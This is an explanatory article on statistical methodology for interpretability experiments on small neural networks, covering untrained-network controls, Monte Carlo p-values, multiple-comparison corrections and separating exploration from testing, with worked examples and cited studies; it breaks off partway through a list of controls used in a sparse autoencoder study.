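# Telling Learned Structure from Chance in Small Neural Network Experiments

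## What learned structure is and what else can look like it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the total to get its activation for that input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A network with 64 hidden units produces 64 hidden activations for every input. These form a point in 64-dimensional space, so inputs can be compared by how close their points are.

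A new network starts with random weights. Training feeds it examples and shifts the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on the task. A run is one complete training of a network from its starting weights. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights, even when both networks do the task equally well.

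Researchers often study what a network has learned by recording its activations for a set of inputs, reducing them to two dimensions for a plot, and looking for clusters or for a pattern that settles as training goes on. They hope to find learned structure, which is a pattern in the activations that exists because of training on the task, beyond what the inputs, the architecture (the layout of units and connections) and the method of analysis produce by themselves. A plot of one trained network isn't enough to identify learned structure, because it doesn't show what those three factors would produce without that training.

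Small networks are well suited to this. A run can take minutes on an ordinary computer, and the experimenter can record every unit, alter any weight and start again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the study of networks' inner workings, counts this access as an advantage over other sciences. (The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish.) But small experiments are also prone to chance findings. They tend to use few inputs and few runs, and the network often has more units than the experimenter has inputs. With 64 units and 40 inputs, for example, each input is a point in 64 dimensions, and barring exact coincidences, a flat boundary can split the 40 points into any two groups, including groups picked by tossing a coin.

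### The example network

In an invented example, a network with 64 hidden units trains for 10,000 steps. The experimenter inspects it on 40 inputs, has a list of 10 concepts that a pattern might correspond to, and can run only 5 seeds. In the plot from the first run, the 40 points start scattered, gather into three clusters, and hardly move over the last few thousand steps.

The tempting conclusion is that the network has learned three categories and settled on them. The settling adds less than it seems to, because many training schedules shrink the weight changes towards the end, and then any pattern stands still. As for the clusters, at least five other explanations would give the same picture:

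- Sampling noise. Forty points drawn from one shapeless cloud have gaps and clumps, and the eye can easily make three groups of them.
- Structure already in the inputs. If the inputs are photographs, some dark, some bright and some in between, almost any network will keep the three sorts apart.
- Structure that any network of that architecture gives. A copy with random weights may sort the same inputs into the same groups.
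- Structure imposed by the analysis. An algorithm with instructions to find three clusters returns three, whatever the data.
- The best of many looks. Three clusters and ten concepts make thirty pairings, and the closest of thirty will look good even if nothing lies behind any of them.

Researchers can run into these lookalikes even when they are watching for them. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) compared trained and untrained recurrent networks (networks that feed their earlier activations back in) by cutting their activity over time into recurring pieces. The trained network had more recurring pieces than the untrained one, but it also had more pieces than there were words in the sequence it was processing. The extra pieces could mean that the network had several patterns for one word or, as acknowledged in the paper, that the clustering algorithm had too many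 clusters.

### Nouns, verbs and a network nobody trained

The best-known early example of reading clusters this way is Elman's (1990) *Finding Structure in Time*, which is also the example whose rival explanations researchers pursued furthest. Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, which a program had generated from 29 words and a set of templates. He encoded each word as a string of 31 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0, so that every pair of words was equally similar. After six passes through the stream, he froze the weights, ran the words through once more and saved the activations of the 150 hidden units for each word, which gave 27,354 patterns. He then averaged the patterns for each word and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages, which arranges items in a tree with similar ones on neighbouring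 branches.

The tree split into verbs and nouns, the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals. No single input carried this information, so it had to come from the order of the words.

Elman clustered 29 averages from one network. He reports no second run and no untrained network for this simulation. In a footnote, he passes on Tony Plate's warning that averaging over contexts could draw the members of a category together "even without learning", because the activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of word. Elman then clustered all the individual patterns and found the same tree, with no occurrence of a word on another word's branch. This addresses much of Plate's concern about averaging, but it shows less about what training contributed. All occurrences of a word share the input that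 drives the units, so they would tend to sit together in an untrained network too.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the simulation and got a worse tree, with nouns and verbs poorly separated in a typical network. Their network also predicted less well, which they thought might be because they coded the words differently. The categories came out much better when they averaged the hidden patterns by the word the network had to predict instead of the word it had just received. They then computed from the text alone how likely each word was to follow each other word. Clustering those probabilities gave a tree very similar to the one from the network's activations averaged by current word. They took this to mean that the network had successfully sampled a statistic of the text. This is compatible with learning if training put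 the statistic into the activations. But the resemblance between clusters and grammar can't establish that, because clustering the text's statistics produces the same resemblance without a network.

In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), Kolen tested an untrained recurrent network with two hidden units and random weights. He fed it the strings, up to eight symbols long, of a small artificial grammar that psychologists had used in learning experiments. The activations clustered by the last two symbols, which determine the state in this grammar, so the clusters also matched the grammar's states. Kolen concluded that this clustering, the field's most cited discovery about training recurrent networks, was "a property independent of its training".

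The reason is geometrical. In a recurrent network each new input applies a fixed transformation to the current activations. If the weights are small, the transformation is a contraction: it brings any two points closer together, multiplying the distance between them by some factor C below 1, or by less. Two histories that end in the same k inputs go through the same k contractions at the end, so they finish close to each other however they began. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the bound for a network of N units whose activations lie between 0 and 1:

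distance ≤ C^k × √N

For 64 units, the largest possible distance is √64 = 8. With C = 0.5, two histories that share their last five inputs end up at most 0.5⁵ × 8 = 0.25 apart, so they form a tight cluster without any training. The cluster is even useful, because recent inputs are often a fair guide to what comes next.

Kolen used a network with two units because they are easy to plot, and a grammar whose state happens to be determined by the last two symbols. He did not show that Elman's division of nouns from verbs would appear in an untrained network of 150 units. His result means only that finding meaningful clusters is not enough to conclude that training made them.

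He also supplied the clearest case of a pattern that is reproducible but not learned. A hundred sets of small random weights will all produce the clustering by recent input. Similarly, if all 5 seeds of the example network give three clusters, the result isn't due to a lucky starting point. But the five runs share their inputs, architecture and analysis, and any pattern that comes from those will appear in all five.

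However, untrained networks can differ from one another. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) measured structure in small networks as simplicial complexes, which are sets of points joined into edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each of two architectures, the study compared a trained network with three untrained ones on the same inputs. The untrained complexes were not consistently smaller than the trained ones, and their sizes varied strongly with the seed. Of the 24 untrained complexes, two had only unconnected points and three reached dimension four. Four of the eight trained complexes also reached dimension four. With only one untrained network for comparison, an experimenter could have found that the trained network had larger complexes or that it did not, depending on the seed.

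### Putting numbers on the comparison

Suppose the experimenter scores cluster separation from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The trained example network scores 0.62, while points drawn from featureless noise score 0.20 on average, so the clusters look impressive.

The experimenter then makes 20 untrained networks of the same architecture and runs the same analysis on them with the same 40 inputs. Their scores average 0.50, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.05, and the highest is 0.58. These 20 scores are a sample from the null distribution, the range of values a measurement takes when the claimed structure (here, whatever training added) is absent.

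The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null distribution were the whole story. With B null scores, of which k reach or exceed the observed one, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard estimate:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

None of the 20 untrained networks reached 0.62, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one had, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. The added 1 counts the observed score as one more possible draw from the null distribution. This keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold, but it also prevents p from falling below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of untrained networks. With only 5 untrained networks, the smallest possible p is 1/6, or about 0.17, no matter how distinct the clusters are. The calculation of p assumes that training added nothing, so p cannot measure the probability that the network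 learned nothing.

A p-value indicates whether a difference is surprising, and an effect size measures how large it is. One common form of effect size divides the difference by the spread of the null scores, which here gives (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.05 = 2.4 standard deviations. The training increment is the plain difference between the trained network and the untrained ones, 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. The trained network scores 0.42 above noise, but untrained networks already account for 0.30 of that, or about 71%. The example network is therefore far more clustered than chance, but mostly for reasons unrelated to training.

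Real measurements also show structure in untrained networks. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) tested image networks for closure, the tendency to treat fragments of a shape as the whole shape. The trained network showed closure, and the same network showed it more weakly before training. Even the weaker effect was far too large to be noise (a t statistic of 19.7, where about 2 usually counts as significant). Only the difference between the two effects can be attributed to training, and in some cases that difference may be undetectable. *The Dead Salmons* reports a test on BERT, a language model much larger than the networks discussed here. Simple classifiers using BERT's activations distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones well above chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the result at any layer from that of 100 copies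 with random weights.

Tiňo and colleagues recommended essentially this comparison when they wrote that researchers should always test a trained recurrent network against "null" models extracted before training. An increment of 0.12 doesn't show whether training kept the clusters that scored 0.50 and added to them, or replaced them with others that score slightly better, because the difference would be 0.12 in both cases.

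### Three claims that need different evidence

Even a solid increment supports only the first of three common claims about a cluster plot, that the network learned the pattern. The evidence that the pattern came from training is a comparison with networks that lack that training. The second claim is that the network uses the pattern. To test this, the experimenter has to change the pattern inside the network and see whether the output changes. The third is that the pattern appears in every run, which is a claim about the training procedure and can be tested only by training again.

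Any of these can hold without the others. Kolen's clusters appear in run after run, although training did not produce them. He also pointed out that one can always attach an output layer that gives each cluster in a random network its correct label. The finished network would then use, and depend entirely on, clusters it had not learned. Conversely, a probe (a simple model trained to predict some property from the activations) may read a concept off the hidden units even though no later part of the network uses it. One of the field's standard errors, according to *The Dead Salmons*, is to report that a concept is readable as evidence that the network computes it.

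A pattern can also be learned in one run and missing from the next. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most work on circuits, the groups of units that carry out a particular computation, covers a single model, often at a single point in its training. They cite findings that changed with the seed. For example, sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, can learn different features when they start from different random weights. They add that anyone who compares seeds has already decided to treat whatever differs between them as noise. Sometimes that decision is wrong. If three of the example network's five runs form the clusters and two solve the task some other way, the clusters may still be learned structure in those three.

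The unit of replication, which is what must be repeated independently to test a claim, therefore depends on the claim. The experimenter would learn much more about the first network by showing it 4,000 inputs instead of 40, but would still have a sample of one for the claim about every run.

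## Stating the claim before testing it, and counting how much was searched

Almost no result can contradict the claim "There are clusters in the activations." If three clusters fail to appear at step 10,000, the experimenter can look at an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from partway through training), change the plotting method or try four clusters. Each is reasonable, but with enough tries something will turn up in almost any data. To test the claim, the experimenter has to decide beforehand which analysis counts and what result would refute it.

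In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt consider the shortage of falsifiable claims the main obstacle to reliable research on the inner workings of networks. They are particularly wary of visualizations. A striking plot can leave researchers feeling sure they understand a network even when it misrepresents the network, and they can read their own expectations into it. Morcos and Leavitt still want researchers to use their intuitions, but as a source of hypotheses to test.

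For the example network, a testable version of the claim might be:

> After 10,000 training steps, the networks from seeds 3, 4 and 5 each have a higher separation score than any of 20 untrained networks given the same 40 new inputs. The score is computed by running k-means with three clusters on all 64 hidden activations for those inputs.

K-means sorts points into a chosen number of groups by their distance from each group's centre. A single trained seed that scores no higher than the best untrained network refutes the claim. This test is strict because, if training made no difference to the score, the three trained networks would take the top three places among the 23 only about once in 1,771 times. The experimenter might also set a smallest difference worth reporting, say 0.05, since a tiny improvement can pass the test if the scores vary little.

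Some smaller decisions also belong in the written plan, such as whether to rescale the units and how many times to restart k-means. The most important of these is what to do with a run that never learns the task. There may be good reasons to leave it out, but a researcher who has already seen that it has no clusters will find them much more easily.

The number three came from looking at the first run. That is fine, because the first run isn't part of the test.

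### How many correlations look good by chance

Suppose the experimenter now wants to know what the clusters mean, and correlates each of the 64 units with each of the 10 concepts across the 40 inputs. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. There are 64 × 10 = 640 of them. If no unit has anything to do with any concept, the correlations still scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of

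1/√(n − 1) = 1/√39 ≈ 0.16

where n is the number of inputs. A correlation has a p-value below 0.05 if it is beyond about 0.31 in either direction. On average 5% of the 640, or 32, will get that far by luck. If the 640 are independent, the largest will typically be about 0.50, with a p-value near 0.001. Shown alone, as 40 dots on a visible slope, it would look like a discovery.

The average of 32 holds even if the units are not independent, but the number in any one run can be far from it. When many units behave alike, a concept that happens to match one of them matches them all, so one run may have 5 such correlations and another 80. Finding 60 instead of 32 is therefore only weak evidence of learned structure.

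Brain imaging had this problem on a larger scale, as Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead 18-inch salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the volume. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity. After correction for the number of tests, none passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

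A threshold of 0.001 lets through about 8 of 8,064 voxels by chance. The salmon had twice that number, but neither the excess nor a tidy cluster is strong evidence of a real response. The researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual, which makes neighbouring voxels share their noise and false positives appear in clumps. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which pure noise almost always produced at least one "significant" cluster under a common rule, p < 0.005 and at least 10 voxels. They also found that between 60% and 75% of brain-imaging papers from 2008 in five journals had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, the share was 9 out of 42.

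*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment that ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then correlated the principal components of these averages, the directions in which they vary most, with whether the review was positive or negative. Several components correlated with sentiment, although the network had not been trained. The paper calls these correlations spurious. When many components are tested, some are likely to match the labels by chance.

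They also trained a simple probe on the same activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on unseen sentences. Correcting for the number of tests may not remove this result, because even random weights preserve information about which words a sentence contains, and those words are related to sentiment. The comparison with untrained networks is needed to rule out this explanation.

### Correcting for the search

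In the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, the experimenter divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/640 = 0.000078, and accepts only p-values below that. With 40 inputs, a correlation must be at least 0.58 to pass. The correction limits the familywise error rate, the probability of one or more false positives across all the tests, to 5%, however the tests are related. The table gives the Bonferroni threshold for searches of different sizes in the example network.

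| What the experimenter searches | Correlations | Size needed with 40 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One unit and one concept, named beforehand | 1 | 0.31 |
| Ten pairs, named beforehand | 10 | 0.44 |
| All 64 units, one concept | 64 | 0.51 |
| All 64 units, all 10 concepts | 640 | 0.58 |
| The same, at 4 checkpoints in each of 5 runs | 12,800 | 0.66 |

Bonferroni correction also misses many real relationships. If a unit's true correlation with a concept is 0.5, the correlation measured on 40 inputs will exceed the corrected threshold of 0.58 only about a quarter of the time. If the experimenter had named that one pair beforehand, the threshold would be lower and the unit would pass about nine times in ten. Bonferroni suits a short list of tests, or a claim that a single false positive would invalidate.

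False discovery rate control is more lenient. It limits the share of false positives that the experimenter can expect among the results reported as discoveries. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and q is the tolerated share, often 0.05. The first k results then count as discoveries. With 640 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.000078 if it is to pass by itself, exactly as with Bonferroni, but the limit for the 20th is 0.0016. If the 20th smallest p-value is 0.0012 and no later one is under its own limit, all 20 pass, and the experimenter should expect about one of them to be false. A correlation of 0.49 could be on that list, though it would fail Bonferroni by a wide margin.

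This suits a search for candidates to follow up, where one false positive in twenty does little harm. It doesn't suit a paper that discusses only the most interesting of the twenty, because the 5% applies to the list as a whole, not to any particular item. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A stricter version without that assumption divides q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where the sum is about 7 for 640 tests.

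The third method, permutation of the maximum, is often the best choice for a small network. A permutation test shuffles labels or pairings many times to build the null distribution. Here the experimenter:

1. shuffles which input goes with which set of concept labels, keeping the 10 labels of each input together;
2. computes all 640 correlations again and writes down only the largest, ignoring its sign;
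3. repeats this, say, 999 times;
4. accepts a correlation in the real data only if it is larger than 95% of those maxima.

Like Bonferroni, the permutation threshold controls the familywise error rate, but it also accounts for how much the units overlap, because shuffling leaves the activations unchanged. In an extreme case where the 64 units are 8 different units with 8 copies each, there are only 80 different correlations, and the permutation threshold falls to about 0.52 while Bonferroni's stays at 0.58. The method requires interchangeable inputs. If the 40 inputs are 10 photographs in four versions each, the four versions of each photograph have to stay together in the shuffle.

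Correction for multiple comparisons was contentious when the dead salmon study appeared. Murphy, in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, notes that some researchers thought it too conservative and likely to miss true effects, and that Bennett suggested reporting results both with and without it. Bennett and colleagues agree that Bonferroni correction is too conservative, because neighbouring voxels are so strongly related, and recommend the less strict methods. Reporting both is easy for a small network, because all 640 correlations fit in one plot with a line at the corrected threshold.

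### Searches that nobody counts

All three corrections depend on knowing what the experimenter searched. The 640 correlations are easy to count because one piece of code computes them all. But the experimenter may also have looked at several checkpoints, tried different plot settings and abandoned a run or two that looked messy. In a deeper network, the experimenter can also choose among layers, and when comparing two networks, can pick the best pair of layers.

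Suppose the experimenter looked at 4 checkpoints in each of the 5 runs, picked the strongest correlation, and corrected for only 640 tests. The search actually covered 20 × 640 = 12,800 correlations. Each set of 640 has about a 5% chance of a false positive above 0.58, so we would expect about one across the 20 sets. If the sets are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, which lowers the figure, but five independent runs with one checkpoint each would already give about 22%. Even with a Bonferroni threshold computed correctly for 640 tests, the experimenter would report a false positive far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

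Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the effect of this kind of flexibility in psychology, where they call the choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments on random data, with 20 observations in each group and no real effect, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses reached p < 0.05. With a single fixed analysis the answer would be 5%. It rose to:

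- 9.5% with two related outcome measures, tested separately and as an average;
- 7.7% when the researcher added 10 observations per group if the first test failed;
- 11.7% with the option of adjusting for gender;
- 12.6% with three conditions and the freedom to drop one;
- 60.7% with all four together.

Each of these has a close counterpart in work on networks. The experimenter can choose between two measures of cluster separation, train more seeds if the first few don't show the hoped-for result, adjust for the brightness of the photographs, or leave out one type of input. Adding seeds one at a time is especially risky. In the simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group and tested again after each additional one, up to 50, found a false effect 22% of the time.

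To show how far this can go, the same researchers ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than the others (p = 0.040). The researchers got this result without falsifying anything, by using the freedom that psychologists commonly allowed themselves. In their view, most people who do this aren't being dishonest. The right choice is often ambiguous, and people tend to settle on the one that gives the result they want.

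If code makes all the choices, the experimenter can include the whole search in the permutation test by trying every checkpoint and setting again on each shuffle and keeping the best result. This doesn't work for choices made by eye, because nobody can say how many plots a person would have looked at, or which would have seemed worth pursuing, if the data had been different.

### Exploring on some runs and testing on others

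A simple remedy is to search without restriction and then test the result on data that played no part in the search. The experimenter might explore using seeds 1 and 2 and the original 40 inputs, with no limit on plots, checkpoints or concepts. Once a claim emerges, the experimenter writes it down, freezes the analysis code, and only then trains seeds 3, 4 and 5 and collects 40 new inputs. Waiting to train the last three seeds removes any temptation to peek at their results.

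Testing on fresh inputs greatly lowers the correlation needed. Suppose the best of the 640 correlations in the first run was 0.50, between unit 17 and brightness. On the original inputs, this is about what luck would produce. On 40 fresh inputs, only that pair is tested, so a correlation of 0.31 is enough. Bennett and colleagues make the same exception for brain scans, where a researcher can use a looser threshold to pick a region in one half of the data if the test then uses the other, independent half.

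The fresh inputs also give a fairer estimate of how strong the relationship is, so the correlation measured on them is the one to report. The correlation in the original data is usually too high because the search tends to select relationships that noise has strengthened. Bennett and colleagues distinguish this "non-independence error" from the problem of multiple tests, and correcting the p-value does not fix it.

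A claim about the training procedure still needs fresh runs. These can't retest the same unit, because unit 17 in seed 3 doesn't correspond to unit 17 in seed 1. In a new run, the experimenter can only test whether some unit tracks brightness, which means searching through 64 units, with a threshold of about 0.51.

If the test fails, the experimenter can use seeds 3 to 5 to explore why, but any revised claim then needs runs with new seeds, and a budget of 5 leaves none. Someone who expects to revise the claim should save a seed, or test the first version only on new inputs.

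Readers also need to know which parts of the work were search and which were test. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed rules that included deciding when data collection will end before it begins, reporting every measure and condition, and also giving the results with any excluded data put back in. Their later paper, *False-Positive Citations* (2018), puts particular weight on preregistration, which means publicly recording an analysis plan before collecting the data. For a small network, publishing a dated copy of the frozen code before the test runs begin serves much the same purpose.

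The objection to all this is that it would stifle exploration, the source of most ideas about networks. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose shared standards for checking interpretability research, and they acknowledge the worry that formal rules could hamper creativity or impose requirements that make no sense for some projects. They reply that the standards should be minimal, that each should have a justification, and that the community should drop any that prove arbitrary. They have not yet tried out the proposal, so nobody knows whether the standards would stay minimal in practice.

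*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't apply its statistical framework to exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems right, provided that the work is labeled as exploratory. An experimenter can report that four of 640 correlations in two runs looked interesting, but the exemption ends if they report one of the four alone with its original p-value. Simmons and colleagues conceded that psychologists sometimes can't make every decision in advance, and new participants cost money. An experimenter whose runs take minutes has less excuse for not settling those decisions and then testing the hypothesis on new runs.

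## Choosing the control: untrained networks, shuffled data and matched noise

The written claim about the example network compares it with 20 untrained networks. That is usually the best comparison for a claim about learning, but it can't settle every question. Some alternatives are so easy to beat that beating them means very little.

A control can rule out an explanation only if that explanation also applies to the control. Untrained networks share the trained network's inputs, architecture and analysis, so if the trained network shows stronger clusters than all of them, those three factors can't fully explain the clusters. But training on some other task might have produced the clusters too, and untrained networks can't rule that out because they haven't been trained at all.

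The table lists the main options. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends most of them and asks researchers to report which one they chose, because each tests a different explanation.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Explanation excluded if the trained network beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-initialisation | Inputs, architecture, analysis | Everything training did to the weights | Any network of this shape shows the pattern |
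| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The same, plus the trained first stage | What the later layers learned | The pattern was already in the embeddings |
| Shuffled weights | Every trained weight value in each layer | Which connection has which value | The pattern comes from the size of the weights |
| Training on shuffled labels | Inputs, architecture, training procedure | The link between inputs and correct answers | Any training on these inputs gives the pattern |
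| Early checkpoint | The seed and all training so far | Later training | The pattern was there by that step |
| Shuffled pairings | The trained activations and the concept labels | Which label belongs to which input | The match is luck |
| Random rotation | All distances between activation vectors | The identity of individual units | Any set of directions matches as well as the units do |
| Noise with matched mean and covariance | Each unit's average and spread, and the correlations between units | Gaps, clumps and any finer shape | A stretched but shapeless cloud gives the same score |

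### Changing the weights

In full re-initialisation, the experimenter redraws every weight from the distribution used at the start of training. This removes all the effects of training, which is sometimes more than the experimenter wants. Training often makes the weights larger as well as changing their arrangement. If the units squash their totals into the range from −1 to 1, larger weights push activations towards the two ends, where the points look like clusters. A trained network can then look more clustered than an untrained one only because its weights are larger.

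Shuffling the trained weights within each layer tests for this. Suppose the trained example network scores 0.62, the untrained networks score 0.50, and 20 shuffled copies of the trained network score 0.57 on average (all invented numbers). The size of the weights then accounts for 0.07 of the training increment of 0.12, and their arrangement accounts for the other 0.05.

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, used both controls on image classifiers. He looked for clusters in the weights instead of the activations, meaning groups of units with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks were typically more clustered than randomly initialised ones, and often more clustered than random networks with the same distribution of weights. For networks that had been pruned by setting many weights to zero, he shuffled either all the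 weights or only the non-zero ones. Shuffling only the non-zero weights preserves which units are connected.

Language models need another variant of the control because training also shapes their first stage, a table of embeddings that gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a vector. If the experimenter keeps the trained table and randomises the blocks of layers after it, any excess in the trained model over this control must come from its blocks. In a small network with several layers, the experimenter can keep the trained first layer and randomise the rest.

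Randomising a few layers at a time can show which ones matter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an early test of methods meant to highlight the parts of an image a classifier relies on. They randomised a classifier block by block, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from one method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change even as the model degraded, so they could not have depended on what the network had learned. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a photographed bird after several blocks had been randomised, so anyone judging by eye would have missed how much they had changed. Their correlation with the original maps, taking the signs of the values into account, had fallen to zero almost at once. To test activations in an ordinary layered network, the experimenter should start from the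 input side, because a layer's activations depend only on the layers before it.

An early checkpoint works as a control for claims about when a pattern appeared. If the clusters score 0.61 at step 500 and 0.62 at step 10,000, the last 9,500 steps contributed little to them. The checkpoint at step 0 is an untrained network with the same starting weights as the trained one, so the experimenter can compare each run with its own starting point.

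### Changing the data or the activations

Another control is a network trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks this way until their outputs matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Such a network has been trained for thousands of steps on the same inputs, so it is a stricter control than an untrained one for checking whether any training would create the pattern. A network trained on a different real task is useful for the same reason.

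Shuffling pairings, as in the permutation test for the 640 correlations, takes less work because it requires no new network. It tests whether a match is due to chance, but not whether training produced it. An untrained network can pass the test too, because its units can also follow the brightness of the photographs, and shuffling the brightness values also destroys that match.

Rotation is the control that experimenters can most easily misuse. To rotate the activations, the experimenter multiplies every activation vector by the same random orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the whole cloud of points without stretching it. For any two inputs with activations x and y,

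‖Qx − Qy‖ = ‖x − y‖

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. All distances stay the same, and so do any clusters based on distance. If the experimenter used 20 rotated copies as the control for cluster separation, all 20 would score 0.62, the same as the original, and p would be 21/21 = 1. That would be true of the most distinct clusters imaginable.

Random rotation is a useful control for claims about single units. After the rotation, each of the 64 new axes is a random mixture of the old units. If the best rotated axis follows brightness as closely as unit 17 does, unit 17 is not special, though the layer still carries information about brightness. Any rescaling of the units has to come before the rotation, because rescaling afterwards changes the distances that rotation preserves.

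Matched noise keeps the overall stretch of the cloud but removes the clusters. When inputs are scarce, a simple way to generate it starts by subtracting the average activation vector from each of the 40 vectors. For each noise point, you then multiply each of the 40 differences by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, add up the results, divide by √39 and add the average back. These points have, on average, the same mean and covariance as the real activations, but they fill the gaps between groups. If the trained network's activations cluster more strongly than this noise, the clusters are more than an elongated cloud that k-means has cut in three. They may still not come from training, since the clusters that Kolen found in a random network could also beat matched noise.

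### How many control networks

The formula from the first comparison, p = (1 + k) / (B + 1), works with any control that the experimenter can redraw at random. Here B is the number of controls, and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network. This is a Monte Carlo test, meaning that the experimenter builds the null distribution by random simulation instead of deriving it. The formula works because, if the trained network were one more draw from the null distribution, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1).

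With B = 19 control networks, the smallest possible p is exactly 0.05, so 20 are enough for a result below the usual threshold. As *The Dead Salmons* points out, the test is valid for any B. A larger B gives finer p-values and allows more controls to beat the trained network before p rises above the threshold. With 20 controls, just one that beats it by chance is enough to push p above 0.05. With 100 controls, four can beat it and p is still 5/101, just under 0.05.

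An experimenter who searches through 640 correlations would need 12,799 untrained networks to pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000078. If the experimenter instead compares only the largest of the 640 correlations in the trained network with the largest in each untrained one, 20 untrained networks are again enough.

Several recent studies have used only a few untrained networks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* had three per architecture, and for one architecture, five of the 12 untrained complexes were larger than the trained complex for the same group of inputs. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small language models and compared them with only three random ones. On two tests of how well the models' activations predict brain responses to language, every model trained on English stories beat every random model, but the difference was not significant after correction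 for multiple tests (p = 0.145), largely because three networks give a poor estimate of how much random networks vary. Creating more untrained networks takes almost no compute, so this problem is easy to avoid.

The 20 values also have to come from 20 separate networks, because 20 analyses of one untrained network would mostly measure the same random weights.

Comparing one trained network with many untrained ones supports a claim about that network. To support a claim about the training procedure, the experimenter can compare each of the five trained runs with the same network at step 0, before training. If training had no effect on the score, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all five would be positive with probability 1/32, or about 0.031.

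### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons* applies the Monte Carlo test to three probes on language models, each with 100 randomised copies as the control. In all three, 10-fold cross-validation keeps the test examples out of the probes' training data.

The first is the sentiment test that found no layer of BERT distinguishable from its random copies. It used 1,000 sentences, and each layer's probe received the activations averaged over a sentence. BERT's margin over the random copies rose clearly in the later layers, so concluding that training contributed nothing would be wrong.

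In the second experiment, the probes labelled each token in 500 sentences with its part of speech. Accuracy on BERT peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers beat the random copies. Even there, BERT's advantage over the random copies was much smaller than its advantage over always guessing the most common label. The other layers still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

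In the third case, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in the model Pythia-160m. The control kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45, some 100 standard deviations above guessing. With the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and their lead was about 25 standard deviations by the final layers.

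That last figure measures how reliable the lead is, not how large. If the random copies barely differ from one another, their standard deviation is tiny, and even a slight improvement can be many standard deviations. The choice of control also matters because the embeddings are trained, so some of the 0.45 may well be learned. This experiment tests only what the blocks added to the 0.45.

All three probes would have been easy to report as discoveries if the only comparison had been with guessing. A random network of the right shape is a much harder opponent. (Researchers also use control tasks, where the probe has to learn arbitrary labels, to find out how much the probe itself can memorise.)

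### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, raise the same question on a larger scale. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature based on text that activates it, then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. They treat good predictions as a sign that the feature is interpretable.

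Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four controls:

- all weights redrawn at random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
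- the model's own weights at step 0;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding at every occurrence of a token.

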